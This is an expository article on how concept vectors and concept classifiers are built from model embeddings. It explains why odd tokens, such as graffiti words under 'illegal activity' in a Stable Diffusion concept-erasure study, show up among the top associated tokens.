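# Spurious token associations in concept representations and concept classifiers

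## Tokens, concept vectors and concept classifiers

A machine learning model that handles text or images turns every input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and it also holds a vector for every word in its vocabulary. To study how such a model represents a broad idea such as "illegal activity", researchers collect examples that show the idea and examples that do not, and compute a vector for the idea from the two groups. They can use that vector as a classifier to flag new inputs. They can also look up which vocabulary words have the most similar vectors, and these words are often odd. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, looked up the nearest words for "illegal activity" in an image generator, and five of their sixteen lists concerned graffiti and street art. Readers need to know how the vector and the list are made to judge what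 such a word means for the classifier.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rarer words stay in pieces called subword fragments. The vocabulary that Cai and colleagues searched has "graffiti" as a whole token, along with the fragments "graf" and "inciner", the beginning of "incinerate".

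Small choices in a tokenizer's design affect any word list drawn from it. The tokenizer in the Cai study lower-cases all text first, so "Polish" and "polish" share a token. BERT, a language model from Google, uses two hash signs to mark a piece that continues a word. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) used those marks to rejoin pieces into words before ranking the words by their influence on a classifier. A ranking of the raw vocabulary also includes the fragments.

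An embedding is the vector by which a model represents a token, a text or an image. The usual measure of how related two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For a and (−4, 3), the dot product is 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. For a and (6, 8), the cosine is 1 even though the second vector is twice as long, because cosine depends only on direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and their similarities can be far smaller than 0.96. In the Cai study, for example, the best-matching tokens for "illegal activity"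 score between 0.08 and 0.23.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents text and images in a shared space so that they can be compared. Its text encoder and image encoder produce vectors of the same length. The team trained them together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch has more than a billion possible combinations of image and text, and training raises the cosine similarity of the 32,768 true pairs while lowering that of the others. The training uses whatever text people put beside pictures rather than definitions, and Radford and colleagues mention the wide variety of "descriptions, comments, and related text" it includes. As a result, a word's vector ends up close to those of the images the word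 tends to accompany. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process the user's prompt.

### Three ways to obtain a concept vector

All three constructions start from embeddings or internal activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. The first two also need a concept dataset, which contains examples labelled as showing the concept (positives) or not (negatives).

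The simplest takes the average of each class and subtracts:

$$v=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}h_j^{-}$$

Each h is the vector of one example, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. If the positives are (5, 4) and (3, 6) and the negatives are (0, 1) and (2, 1), the class means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and the difference in means is (3, 4). Some researchers use the mean of the positives alone. This gives a vector with the same direction but a different length if they first shift all the data so that the overall mean is zero.

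It is easy to see from the formula how incidental matter enters. Suppose, as much work in this area does, that a model's activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction u_k and a strength f_k. Then

$$v=\sum_k\left(\bar f_k^{+}-\bar f_k^{-}\right)u_k$$

where the bars denote class averages. Every feature whose average strength differs between positives and negatives contributes, in proportion to that difference. Whether the feature has anything to do with the definition of the concept plays no part in the sum.

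The second construction trains a linear probe. The probe turns the dot product of an input with a weight vector w into a probability through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and training looks for the weights that make the true labels most probable:

$$v=\arg\min_w\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log\sigma(h_i\cdot w)+(1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(h_i\cdot w)\right)\right]$$

The label y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The resulting vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. A probe weights features by how much they help predict the training labels, not necessarily by the difference between their averages in the two classes. In the training set, an incidental feature can help as much as a defining one.

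For the third, a clustering algorithm such as k-means assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. Each final centre is a vector of its own:

$$v_j=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{z\in C_j}z$$

where C_j is the set of vectors in cluster j. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, cluster embeddings without looking at the labels and afterwards match each labelled concept to the cluster that detects it best. Cai and colleagues go about it differently. They generate images from prompts with the concept and from the same prompts without it, take the differences between the image embeddings, and cluster those. Their centres are concept prototypes, sixteen for a broad concept such as "illegal activity" and only one for a painter's style.

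With a single cluster, the Cai construction gives the difference in means, because the average of all pairwise differences equals the difference of the averages. With sixteen clusters, the average of their centres, weighted by cluster size, is still that vector. Clustering therefore splits the difference between the two sets of images into several prototypes, so a feature that would have been a small component of one vector can have its own prototype.

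### One vector, two uses

To classify, one takes the dot product of an input's vector with the concept vector and compares the result with a threshold τ:

$$\text{predict the concept if}\quad h\cdot v\ge\tau$$

The dot product is the projection of the input onto the concept's direction, multiplied by the length of v. In the toy example, with v = (3, 4), the positives score 31 and 33, and the negatives score 4 and 10. The midpoint between the class averages is 19.5, and using it as the threshold classifies all four inputs correctly.

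A model produces a vector for every token of a text or every patch of an image, so classifying a whole input requires a way to combine the scores. Goldberg and colleagues compared several ways, choosing each threshold on separate validation data. On photographs of everyday scenes, using the highest single score in the image gave an F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.83, against 0.67 for the average over the image. They also show that single scores can mislead, since in a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vector for "person" gave fairly high scores on the dog.

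*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these simple classifiers on 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma language models. The difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached 0.914. Word choice alone was therefore enough for most of the separation, even though the test included negatives that used a related word in another sense. A high score does not show that a vector has captured the concept behind the words.

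Two vectors with equal detection scores may not be interchangeable, since many directions can separate the same labelled examples and still differ a good deal in other ways. Wu and colleagues also added each vector to the model's activations as it generated text, to push the text towards the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference-in-means vector scored 0.239 and the probe's vector scored 0.098.

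One way they may differ is in the second use, reading. To read a vector, one computes its cosine similarity with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the few tokens that score highest, called the top associated tokens. Cai and colleagues carried their prototypes over from images to text, compared them with the whole CLIP vocabulary, and printed four tokens for each. A person then has to decide what the four tokens have in common.

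The method needs a vector in the same space as the token embeddings. CLIP's shared space is built for such comparisons, but the vector from a probe on a middle layer of a language model may not be in the token embedding space. The researcher then has to choose a way to map the probe's vector into that space, or run each word through the model and collect its activation at the probe's layer. The method also ranks tokens without the context of a sentence, and it always returns a top four, even if no token in the vocabulary is close to the vector.

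### Genuine tokens, spurious tokens and confounds

Wang and colleagues divide the words that influence a text classifier into genuine and spurious tokens. A genuine token causally affects the label because its meaning bears on whether the label is correct, while a spurious token only correlates with the label in the data. In their example, a sentiment classifier rates a disappointed film review as positive because the review contains the name "Spielberg".

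*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about how training moves word embeddings, gives a smaller example. Its miniature dataset has three positive film reviews: "The performances were excellent", "strong and exquisite performances" and "The leads deliver stunning performances". The one negative review is "The movie was horrible". A classifier that looks only for the word "performances" labels all four correctly, but it wrongly labels "lackluster performances" as positive.

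Applying the difference in means to plain word counts produces this mistake. "Performances" occurs once in every positive review and never in the negative one, so its weight is 1. "Excellent", "exquisite" and "stunning" each occur in one of the three positive reviews, so each gets a weight of a third. "Horrible" gets −1, but so do "movie" and "was". "Lackluster" never occurred in training, so it has no weight, and "lackluster performances" scores 1, well on the positive side of a threshold halfway between the classes. The spurious token "performances" outweighs every word of praise because reviewers praise acting in many different words but usually refer to it with the same one.

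The four reviews alone are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of token, because that requires knowing what the label means. Replacing "performances" with "acting" leaves the last review negative, while replacing "lackluster" with "superb" makes it positive. The statistics of a single dataset don't reflect such replacements unless someone adds the edited reviews.

More generally, a confound is any feature that varies with the concept in the data, so that a classifier can use it in place of the concept. In the film reviews, the confound is discussion of acting, and the token "performances" reveals it. Confounds can also be stylistic. In the training data for *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negatives, so any stylistic difference between the two models' text varies with the label for all 500 concepts. The test set partly guards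 against this because GPT-4o mini also wrote its hardest negatives.

### What a strange token in the list can mean

In the word-count example, the list matches the classifier's behaviour because each entry of the vector is the weight of one word. "Performances" is at the top of the list and also drives the prediction. For vectors in a model's embedding space, the two may not match, because the list depends on how the vector aligns with the embeddings of tens of thousands of isolated tokens, many of them fragments, while the classifier's behaviour depends on how the vector aligns with the inputs that actually occur.

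Adding a third dimension to the toy example shows that a token can be close to the concept vector without affecting the classifier's predictions. Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4, 12) and every input has 0 as its third entry. The scores are still 31 and 33 against 4 and 10, so the classifier makes the same decisions. But a token with the embedding (0, 0, 1) now has a cosine similarity of 12/13, or 0.92, with the concept vector, while the token at (4, 3, 0) drops from 0.96 to 0.37. The irrelevant token therefore tops the list. A probe can acquire such a component in ordinary training, because its weights start out random and the labelled examples correct them only along directions in which the examples have nonzero components.

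A strange token near a concept vector may reflect a confound that the classifier uses, or it may come only from the way someone made the list of nearby tokens. In the first case, inputs with the confound but without the concept will score too high, while in the second they will score no higher than any others. The list alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A list with no strange tokens also doesn't rule out a confound, because some confounds, such as GPT-4o mini's prose style, have no token of their own.

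## Graffiti among the prototypes of "illegal activity"

The word lists in the Cai study come from work on image safety. Cai and colleagues, who presented the study at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, wanted to stop Stable Diffusion from producing certain kinds of content, a task researchers call concept erasure. Earlier methods worked for narrow concepts such as Pikachu or Elon Musk, which look much the same in every picture, but did worse on broad ones. For "violence", for example, they mostly removed bloodshed and left gunfights and riots in place. The team instead gave each broad concept sixteen prototypes and listed the nearest words in an appendix to show what the prototypes had captured.

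### How the team built the prototypes

The team first filled in templates to make 400 prompts for each harmful concept, and paired each prompt with a counterpart that lacks the concept. In their example pair for "sexual", both prompts describe an adult couple in a dressing room with the same lighting and camera angle, but one has "artistic nude silhouette" where the other has "casual clothing".

Stable Diffusion 1.4 then produced four images from each prompt and four from its counterpart. The model starts each image from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. The team used the same seeds for both prompts in a pair so that the images would have a similar layout and differ mainly in the concept.

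Within each pair of prompts, the team subtracted the CLIP embedding of every image without the concept from that of every image with it:

$$z_{i,j}-z^{-}_{i,k},\qquad 1\le i\le 400,\quad 1\le j,k\le 4$$

The index i identifies the prompt pair, and j and k identify the images. Each pair gives 4 × 4 = 16 differences, so there are 6,400 for the whole concept. Only four of a pair's 16 differences are between images from the same seed. The other twelve are between images that started from different noise and may differ in many ways. The sixteen prototypes are the centres of the clusters that k-means found in the full set of differences.

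Stable Diffusion is prompted with text, so the team needed a text version of each prototype. They started with a prompt made of random numbers instead of words and adjusted it over 2,000 steps so that the text encoder's output pointed as closely as possible in the direction of the cluster centre. People can't read these prompts because the entries don't have to match any word, so the team relied on lists of the four nearest tokens and added a short description to each list.

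When a user later enters a prompt, the system looks for the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to it. If the similarity is below a threshold, the generator runs as usual. Otherwise it uses the prototype as something to avoid:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)\right]-\beta\left[\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t)\right]$$

In this formula, ε is the noise that the model predicts in the unfinished image z_t, c is the user's prompt, p is the chosen prototype, and α and β set the strength of the two bracketed terms. The first term moves the image towards the user's request, and the second moves it away from the prototype. The threshold makes the matching step a concept classifier for prompts. A prototype about murals will affect any prompt close enough to it, even one unrelated to crime.

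### The graffiti rows

The team put five of the sixteen prototypes for "illegal activity" under the heading "Vandalism":

| Prototype | Top associated tokens, with cosine similarity | Description by Cai and colleagues, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | graf (.18), spraying (.18), tagging (.16), bombing (.15) | Spray painting in progress |
| 5 | graffiti (.23), streetart (.18), banksy (.18), mural (.17) | Large murals in the style of Banksy |
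| 6 | graff (.16), colourful (.13), scribed (.13), tagging (.13) | Chaotic, colourful scribbles on walls |
| 11 | urbanart (.20), sprayed (.18), graffiti (.17), grasso (.17) | Urban decay with painted walls |
| 15 | graffiti (.18), paint (.14), an emoji (.14), wallart (.14) | Paint and palettes |

Vandalism is the largest of the four groups. Illicit trade has four prototypes, break-ins and confinement have four, and criminal identity (masks, cloaks, stolen jewellery) has three. The vandalism prototypes also have higher scores. Their best tokens average .19, against .13 for the other eleven prototypes, and "graffiti" scores .23, the highest of any token for "illegal activity". The high scores show that a single word describes these clusters well, not that graffiti is especially typical of crime. There may be no equally good word for burglary. The best tokens for the prototype about forced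 entry are "door", "fence", "unlocking" and "locked", and none scores above .12.

None of the twenty entries means damage or lack of permission. "Spraying", "tagging" and "bombing" (graffiti writers' slang for covering an area with their names) describe actions that may be offences, while "streetart", "mural", "urbanart" and "wallart" describe art. The word "vandalism" comes from the team's heading and doesn't appear in the lists. Its absence is weak evidence, though, because each list has only four tokens, and a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces can't appear whole.

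Two findings suggest that the graffiti words reflect what the prototypes respond to, and not just how the team made the lists. Such words don't appear in the lists for "sexual", "harassment", "shocking" or "self-harm", as they would if "graffiti" were a token close to everything. The team also searched a collection of images for those nearest to the prototypes, and found scenes of vandalism for one prototype of "illegal activity". So at least some of the five prototypes do concern painted walls, even if an entry such as "grasso" needs another explanation.

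Graffiti words also appear under two other concepts, "hate" and "violence". Three of the twelve prototypes printed for "hate" contain them. One has "graffiti" (.16) with "rune", "monogram" and "stencil", another has "graffiti" (.17) with "stencil", "painter" and "urbanart", and the third has "tagging", "painter", "spraying" and "graf". Under "violence", one list starts with "banksy" (.15), followed by "escobar", "robber" and "criminal".

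### What the prototypes did to the images

The prototypes work well as an erasure method. Cai and colleagues tested them on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected the prompts in *Safe Latent Diffusion* and sorted them into seven categories, including "illegal activity". In that category, an automatic detector called Q16 flagged 19.4% of images as inappropriate without erasure and 5.5% with the prototypes. A competing method, TRCE, reached 3.4% on illegal activity, but the prototypes had the lowest rate over all seven categories, at 5.2%.

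It is hard to learn much about graffiti from these figures. For this test the team pooled the prototypes of all the categories, so the system had 112 to choose from if each category contributed sixteen. A prompt about a robbery could have matched a prototype of "violence". Cai and colleagues don't report how often the system chose one of the five graffiti prototypes, or how the 5.5% changes without them. They varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128, but only for "sexual" and "shocking".

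The detector also makes these rates harder to interpret. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes how Q16 was made by using a dataset of social and moral values to steer CLIP towards inappropriate content. Schramowski and colleagues used Q16 together with a nudity detector and found the combination somewhat oversensitive, with a false-positive rate of about 6% for illegal activity. If Q16 alone behaves similarly, many of the remaining 5.5% may be false alarms, and the gap between 5.5% and 3.4% may not mean much. The measured rate also depends on the set-up. With both detectors, the same unprotected version of Stable Diffusion had a rate of 34% on illegal activity, compared with 19.4% in the later study.

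Schramowski and colleagues found the test prompts through a search engine that ranks images by CLIP similarity to the search term, so CLIP influenced the choice of prompts as well as the prototypes and the grading. If CLIP associates painted walls with wrongdoing, Q16 may flag a harmless mural, and removing the mural would then count as a success.

### Why graffiti?

Cai and colleagues noticed how prominent graffiti was and suggested that the cause was Stable Diffusion's training on captioned images from the internet. They think that people online often associate graffiti with vandalism and property damage, so captions and metadata often label it as illegal, and the model learned the association. They report no test of this, neither a count of captions nor an experiment with the generator. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it requires Stable Diffusion to draw graffiti in response to prompts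 for illegal activity that don't mention walls or paint.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts asked for graffiti. The paper doesn't list its 400 prompts for "illegal activity", but they may be in the code repository it links to. Schramowski and colleagues wrote a general description of unsafe content for their own erasure method, which lists "illegal activity" followed by drug use, theft and "vandalism". Someone writing templates for illegal activity could easily include vandalism too. If so, Stable Diffusion produced graffiti because the prompts called for it, and the prototypes reflect what the template writers think of as illegal.

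One can't work backwards from five prototypes to the number of prompts. The k-means algorithm tries to make the total squared distance between the points and their centres small. Splitting a cluster into two groups of n₁ and n₂ points, whose centres are a distance d apart, lowers that total by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2$$

Suppose 40 differences concern graffiti and form two groups of 20 at a distance of 3, while 200 concern theft and form two groups of 100 at a distance of 1. Giving each graffiti group its own centre reduces the total squared distance by 10 × 9 = 90. Doing the same for theft reduces it by 50 × 1 = 50. If the algorithm has one extra centre, it does better to split the graffiti, although there is five times as much theft. The number of prototypes on a subject therefore depends on how much its pictures vary as well as on how many there are.

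Graffiti might take up more room than its share of the prompts partly because it is easy to see and comes in many styles, while illegality is mostly invisible. An image embedding can only contain what is in the image, and a photograph of someone committing tax fraud just shows a person at a desk. People who label images have the same difficulty. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, the reasons for labelling a picture as theft or robbery include people in masks or dark clothing moving about a house at night, which could also describe residents during a power cut. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe prompts for illegal activity. Its pair for illegal mining contrasts a worker in a modern quarry with a man digging with his bare hands in an unsupported tunnel. Another unsafe prompt asks for a forest at night in the glow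 of a deliberately set wildfire, but the image would look the same if lightning had started the fire.

The rest of the team's table fits this account. Apart from graffiti, the prototypes of "illegal activity" include many things that can be photographed, such as doors, fences, padlocks, masks, cigars, whisky and necklaces, but not fraud, bribery or perjury. The caption hypothesis would need a separate explanation for the padlocks and the whisky, whereas visibility explains them all. The lists for "hate" also support this account, since hatred is no easier to draw than illegality, and they contain words for lettering and hand-held signs as well as for graffiti. Still, visibility can't be the whole explanation, because either the prompts or what the generator learned in training must have put graffiti into the pictures.

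A graffiti prototype could also arise by chance. If half the images with the concept and half the images without it have graffiti in the background, independently of each other, graffiti makes no difference on average. But in a quarter of the individual comparisons only the image with the concept has graffiti, and in another quarter only the image without the concept does. Clustering can collect the first quarter into a prototype for graffiti and the second into a prototype for its absence. The two cancel out in the overall average, but someone who reads the prototypes one at a time will find graffiti among them. Fixed seeds should make this rarer, but they help in only four of every sixteen comparisons. Chance seems an unlikely source for five prototypes out of sixteen, and it is easy to rule out.

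Simple experiments could distinguish these explanations. The first is to search the 400 prompts for words about graffiti, murals and spray paint, remove any prompts that contain them, and rerun the whole procedure. If the graffiti prototypes disappear, they came from the prompts. If they remain, the generator is adding graffiti that the prompts don't request, and the caption hypothesis becomes much more plausible. It would also help to rerun the procedure on someone else's prompts. The pairs in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* are suitable because they are sorted by type of crime, including theft, drug crime and environmental crime, and any that involve graffiti could be left out. Clustering only the comparisons with matching seeds would control for chance.

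Testing whether visibility explains the graffiti prototypes requires a different experiment, with equal numbers of prompts for graffiti, theft, smuggling and fraud. If graffiti still gets several prototypes and fraud gets none, the difference comes from what the pictures look like. One could also include the same share of graffiti prompts in a concept with no legal meaning, such as "outdoor hobbies". If graffiti gets as many prototypes there, its illegality isn't needed to explain its share under "illegal activity".

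The caption hypothesis could be tested in the way Schramowski and colleagues tested a suspected link between Japanese women and nudity in the training data of Stable Diffusion. They searched the training data for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, against an average of 22% over 50 countries. When they gave the generator the same phrase, more than 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, against an average of 35%. The equivalent test here would be to find the training images closest to "illegal activity", generate a few hundred images from that phrase alone, and count the painted walls in both sets, with a neutral phrase for comparison. If the hypothesis is right, both sets should show an excess of painted walls. An excess in the training images alone would not be enough, since the generator might not reproduce it. Because the search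 relies on CLIP, someone would also have to read the captions to show that they call graffiti illegal.

The best guess so far is that graffiti appears among the prototypes because the prompts included some vandalism and vandalism is visually varied. The paper doesn't print the prompts, though, and seeing them could overturn this guess.

### Is the association an error?

If the models do associate graffiti with illegal activity, the association has some basis, since marking someone else's property without permission is an offence in many places. But a mural that the wall's owner commissioned is not an offence, even if it looks the same.

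Graffiti writers themselves treat illegality as central to what they do. Haverford College's *All Big Letters*, an exhibition about their tools and strategies, describes modern graffiti as writing an assumed name, without permission, often enough to build a reputation. SKEME, an early New York writer quoted in the exhibition, says that a graffiti writer has to work illegally. He now paints legal walls and calls the result "graffiti art". By this definition, the word "graffiti" is a good sign of an offence. But the definition depends on whether the writer had permission, which a photograph of the finished wall doesn't show.

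Computer vision researchers have used the appearance of graffiti as a substitute for its legal status. In *Quantifying the presence of graffiti in urban environments*, Tokuda, Cesar and Silva (2019) aimed to map graffiti in São Paulo from street-level photographs. They distinguish tagging, which they call vandalism, from artistic drawings, and they trained their detector on 632 images with hand-marked tags. The photographs do not show whether a wall's owner agreed to the tags, so the detector learned only what tags look like. Tokuda and colleagues say that tagging is unauthorised "most of the times", so its appearance is a useful but imperfect sign of illegality. They also mention a Brooklyn company that was fined 6.7 million dollars for whitewashing murals that included famous graffiti.

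Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) offers a way to sort this out, although it is about text. Eisenstein responds to a proposal by Matt Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse the word's effect. He distinguishes informativeness from invariance. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the probability of the label. A label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature leaves the label unchanged.

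Eisenstein's example is restaurant reviews in which people tend to like the pizza and dislike the sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the tendency, and the probability that a review of pizza is positive is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews are positive. "Pizza" is therefore informative about the sentiment. But replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, so the sentiment is invariant to that change. Eisenstein wants to get rid of this kind of correlation because it will fail wherever people prefer sushi.

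Conversely, a word can matter a great deal to the label without being correlated with it. For example, a dataset might contain four equally common reviews: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. "Delicious" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it is uninformative on its own, but swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment.

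Paint on a wall is like "delicious" in this respect, and permission is like "wasn't". Suppose half of all the pictures in a collection show an offence, and half of the painted walls have the owner's permission and show no other offence. Paint is then uninformative about the label, but the label isn't invariant to it, because removing the paint from an unauthorised wall removes the offence. Colour is more like "pizza", since a red tag is just as illegal as a blue one even if most of the tags in the dataset are blue. By this standard, "colourful" in the list for prototype 6 is a spurious token, and "tagging" in the same list is not. A classifier can read "wasn't" in a review, but permission is rarely visible in a picture, so an image classifier can at best estimate its probability from other cues.

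Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn a similar distinction into two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a label would change if one changed the feature, among examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither:

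$$\text{PN}=P\left(Y_{X\ne x}\ne y\mid X=x,\,Y=y\right)\qquad \text{PS}=P\left(Y_{X=x}=y\mid X\ne x,\,Y\ne y\right)$$

Y with a subscript is the label that the example would have after the change. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS, and they call such features irrelevant. The word "not" often has a high PN and a low PS, so a reader needs it to get the label right but can't rely on it alone. They call such features necessary and argue that many features researchers treat as spurious are in this category. They concede that their definition is strict, since some context can cancel the effect of almost any feature, and suggest that in practice a feature with a high PS can count as genuine.

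Applying this to graffiti requires a definition of the label, for example that the picture shows a breach of the law. Suppose 100 pictures contain graffiti and deserve that label. In 60 the graffiti is the only offence, and in the other 40 someone is selling drugs in front of a painted wall. Removing the graffiti would change 60 labels, so PN is 0.6. Now suppose graffiti is added to 100 lawful scenes with plain walls, in 70 cases without the owner's permission. Those 70 scenes would now deserve the label, so PS is 0.7 and the spuriousness is 0.3. With these invented numbers, graffiti is a fairly good feature, and a classifier that ignored it would miss real offences.

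If the label instead means serious crime that hurts people, removing graffiti changes none of the labels and adding it produces none. PN and PS are then both 0, and graffiti is as irrelevant as the director's name. The concept could also have a third meaning, which is whatever the model associates with the phrase "illegal activity". That is close to what Cai and colleagues set out to find. Under this meaning, the prototypes could be accurate even if all graffiti were legal, because they would describe the model's associations and not the law.

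Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews 287 papers and finds four standards, with some papers using more than one. In 44% of the papers, a correlation is spurious if it fails on new data, in 36% if it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it causes harm, and in 18% if a person wouldn't use it. The link between graffiti and illegal activity may pass the last standard, since many people would take a sprayed wall as a sign of lawbreaking, but it would fail the first in a city that pays for its murals. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without knowledge of the subject. For graffiti, that includes knowing whether the painting was permitted and deciding which offences count as illegal activity.

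The Cai study took its category names from I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues restricted to images that show tangible acts of inappropriate behaviour. Spraying paint on a stranger's wall is such an act, so prototype 2, with "spraying", "tagging" and "bombing", arguably belongs under "illegal activity". By this definition, prototype 5, with its large murals in the style of Banksy, is a mistake because a finished mural shows no act. Prototype 15, which is about paint and palettes, is a mistake for the same reason.

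## Why fragments and unrelated words appear among the top tokens

"Grasso" is one of many puzzling entries in the tables Cai and colleagues published. Prototype 10 of "illegal activity" has "smuggling", "thren", "kilom" and "pant". One list for "hate" includes "inciner" along with "molten" and "propane". The lists for "self-harm" include "capsu" and, in two places, "wexmondays". One prototype of "sexual" has "natureuk" and "receptor" at .07 and "portrait" and "anesthesia" at .06. The team's description of this prototype includes the word "noise".

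These entries probably don't have a single cause. "Inciner" is the start of words like "incinerate", so it fits its list. "Wexmondays" looks like a hashtag, as do "natureuk", "gopdebate" and "blackhistorymonth", which are all single tokens in CLIP's vocabulary. "Thren" may be the end of "brethren", but that doesn't connect it with smuggling.

### What chance alone would give

In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, any vector will be fairly close to some token. Cai and colleagues don't report how close the nearest token would be if there were no real association. The rough estimate below is not from their paper.

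Suppose that token embeddings point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one then averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The highest of N such cosines is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 49,408 tokens, and its vectors have 768 entries. The natural logarithm of 49,408 is 10.8, so the estimate is the square root of 21.6/768, or 0.17. This is slightly too high for a vocabulary of limited size, and the standard correction brings it down:

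$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(\sqrt{2\ln N}-\frac{\ln\ln N+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}\right)\approx 0.15$$

A vector unrelated to any word would therefore still have a nearest token at about .15, and the next three would be at about .14. Doubling the size of the vocabulary would add less than .01, but reducing the number of dimensions from 768 to 512 would raise the corrected estimate to .18.

By this standard, nine of the sixteen lists for "illegal activity" have a top token that scores no higher than chance. The other seven are the five graffiti lists, one that starts with "dealer" (.16) and one that starts with "sith" (.16), the villains in Star Wars. "Graffiti" at .23 is far above the baseline. If embeddings pointed in random directions, fewer than one in ten thousand unrelated vectors would have a token that close.

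However, tokens that score below .15 can still form a meaningful list, because the formula doesn't account for what the words mean. The four words about doors and locks score no higher than .12, but four tokens drawn at random would almost never be so closely related in meaning.

The assumption of random directions also seems to be wrong. If it were right, roughly a thousand tokens would score above .07 for any vector, but the best tokens for the "noise" prototype only reach .07. That prototype is further from the vocabulary than a random direction should be. For "self-harm", the tokens "dency", "burroughs", "refused" and "melancholy" all score .19, although they have little in common. Some coherent lists are below the baseline, and some incoherent ones are above it.

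### Uneven embeddings and the baseline

The embeddings of a trained model usually bunch together in some directions and leave others almost empty, which researchers call anisotropy. A simple case is a component that all the tokens share. Suppose each token embedding t has length 1 and consists of a shared direction m and a part r of its own:

$$t=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,r,\qquad \cos(v,t)=\sqrt{\rho}\,(v\cdot m)+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(v\cdot r)$$

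Here v is the concept vector, also of length 1, and ρ is the typical cosine between two tokens. With ρ = 0.5, both square roots are 0.71. If v is perpendicular to the shared direction, the best chance score falls from .15 to .11. If v has a cosine of 0.1 with the shared direction, every token's score rises by .07 and the best chance score is .18. With a cosine of −0.05, the best chance score is .07. These values of ρ and the cosines are invented, but they show how the same amount of noise could produce both the high scores under "self-harm" and the low ones in the "noise" row.

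This makes the score of "graffiti" less impressive. It is .08 above the simple baseline but only .04 above the jumbled list under "self-harm". The words that come right after it, "streetart", "banksy" and "mural", are better evidence.

Embeddings can also vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied this in 17 language models. They ranked directions by how much the models' output vocabulary vectors vary along them, and computed concept vectors from word pairs for 27 concepts, such as male and female or country and capital. Starting from the highest-variance direction, they needed directions holding 92.6% of the vocabulary's variance on average to cover half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 75.8% for a random vector. The concept vectors thus lie mostly in directions where the vocabulary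 varies little. Differences between the vocabulary vectors of paired words show the opposite pattern.

Subtracting the vectors of paired words could produce this result by itself, because it cancels whatever the two words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on several models with linear probes and with features from sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to break activations into parts). Neither method subtracts one word from another, and the pattern remained, though it isn't equally strong in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the concept vectors and the random vectors both score 77.1%.

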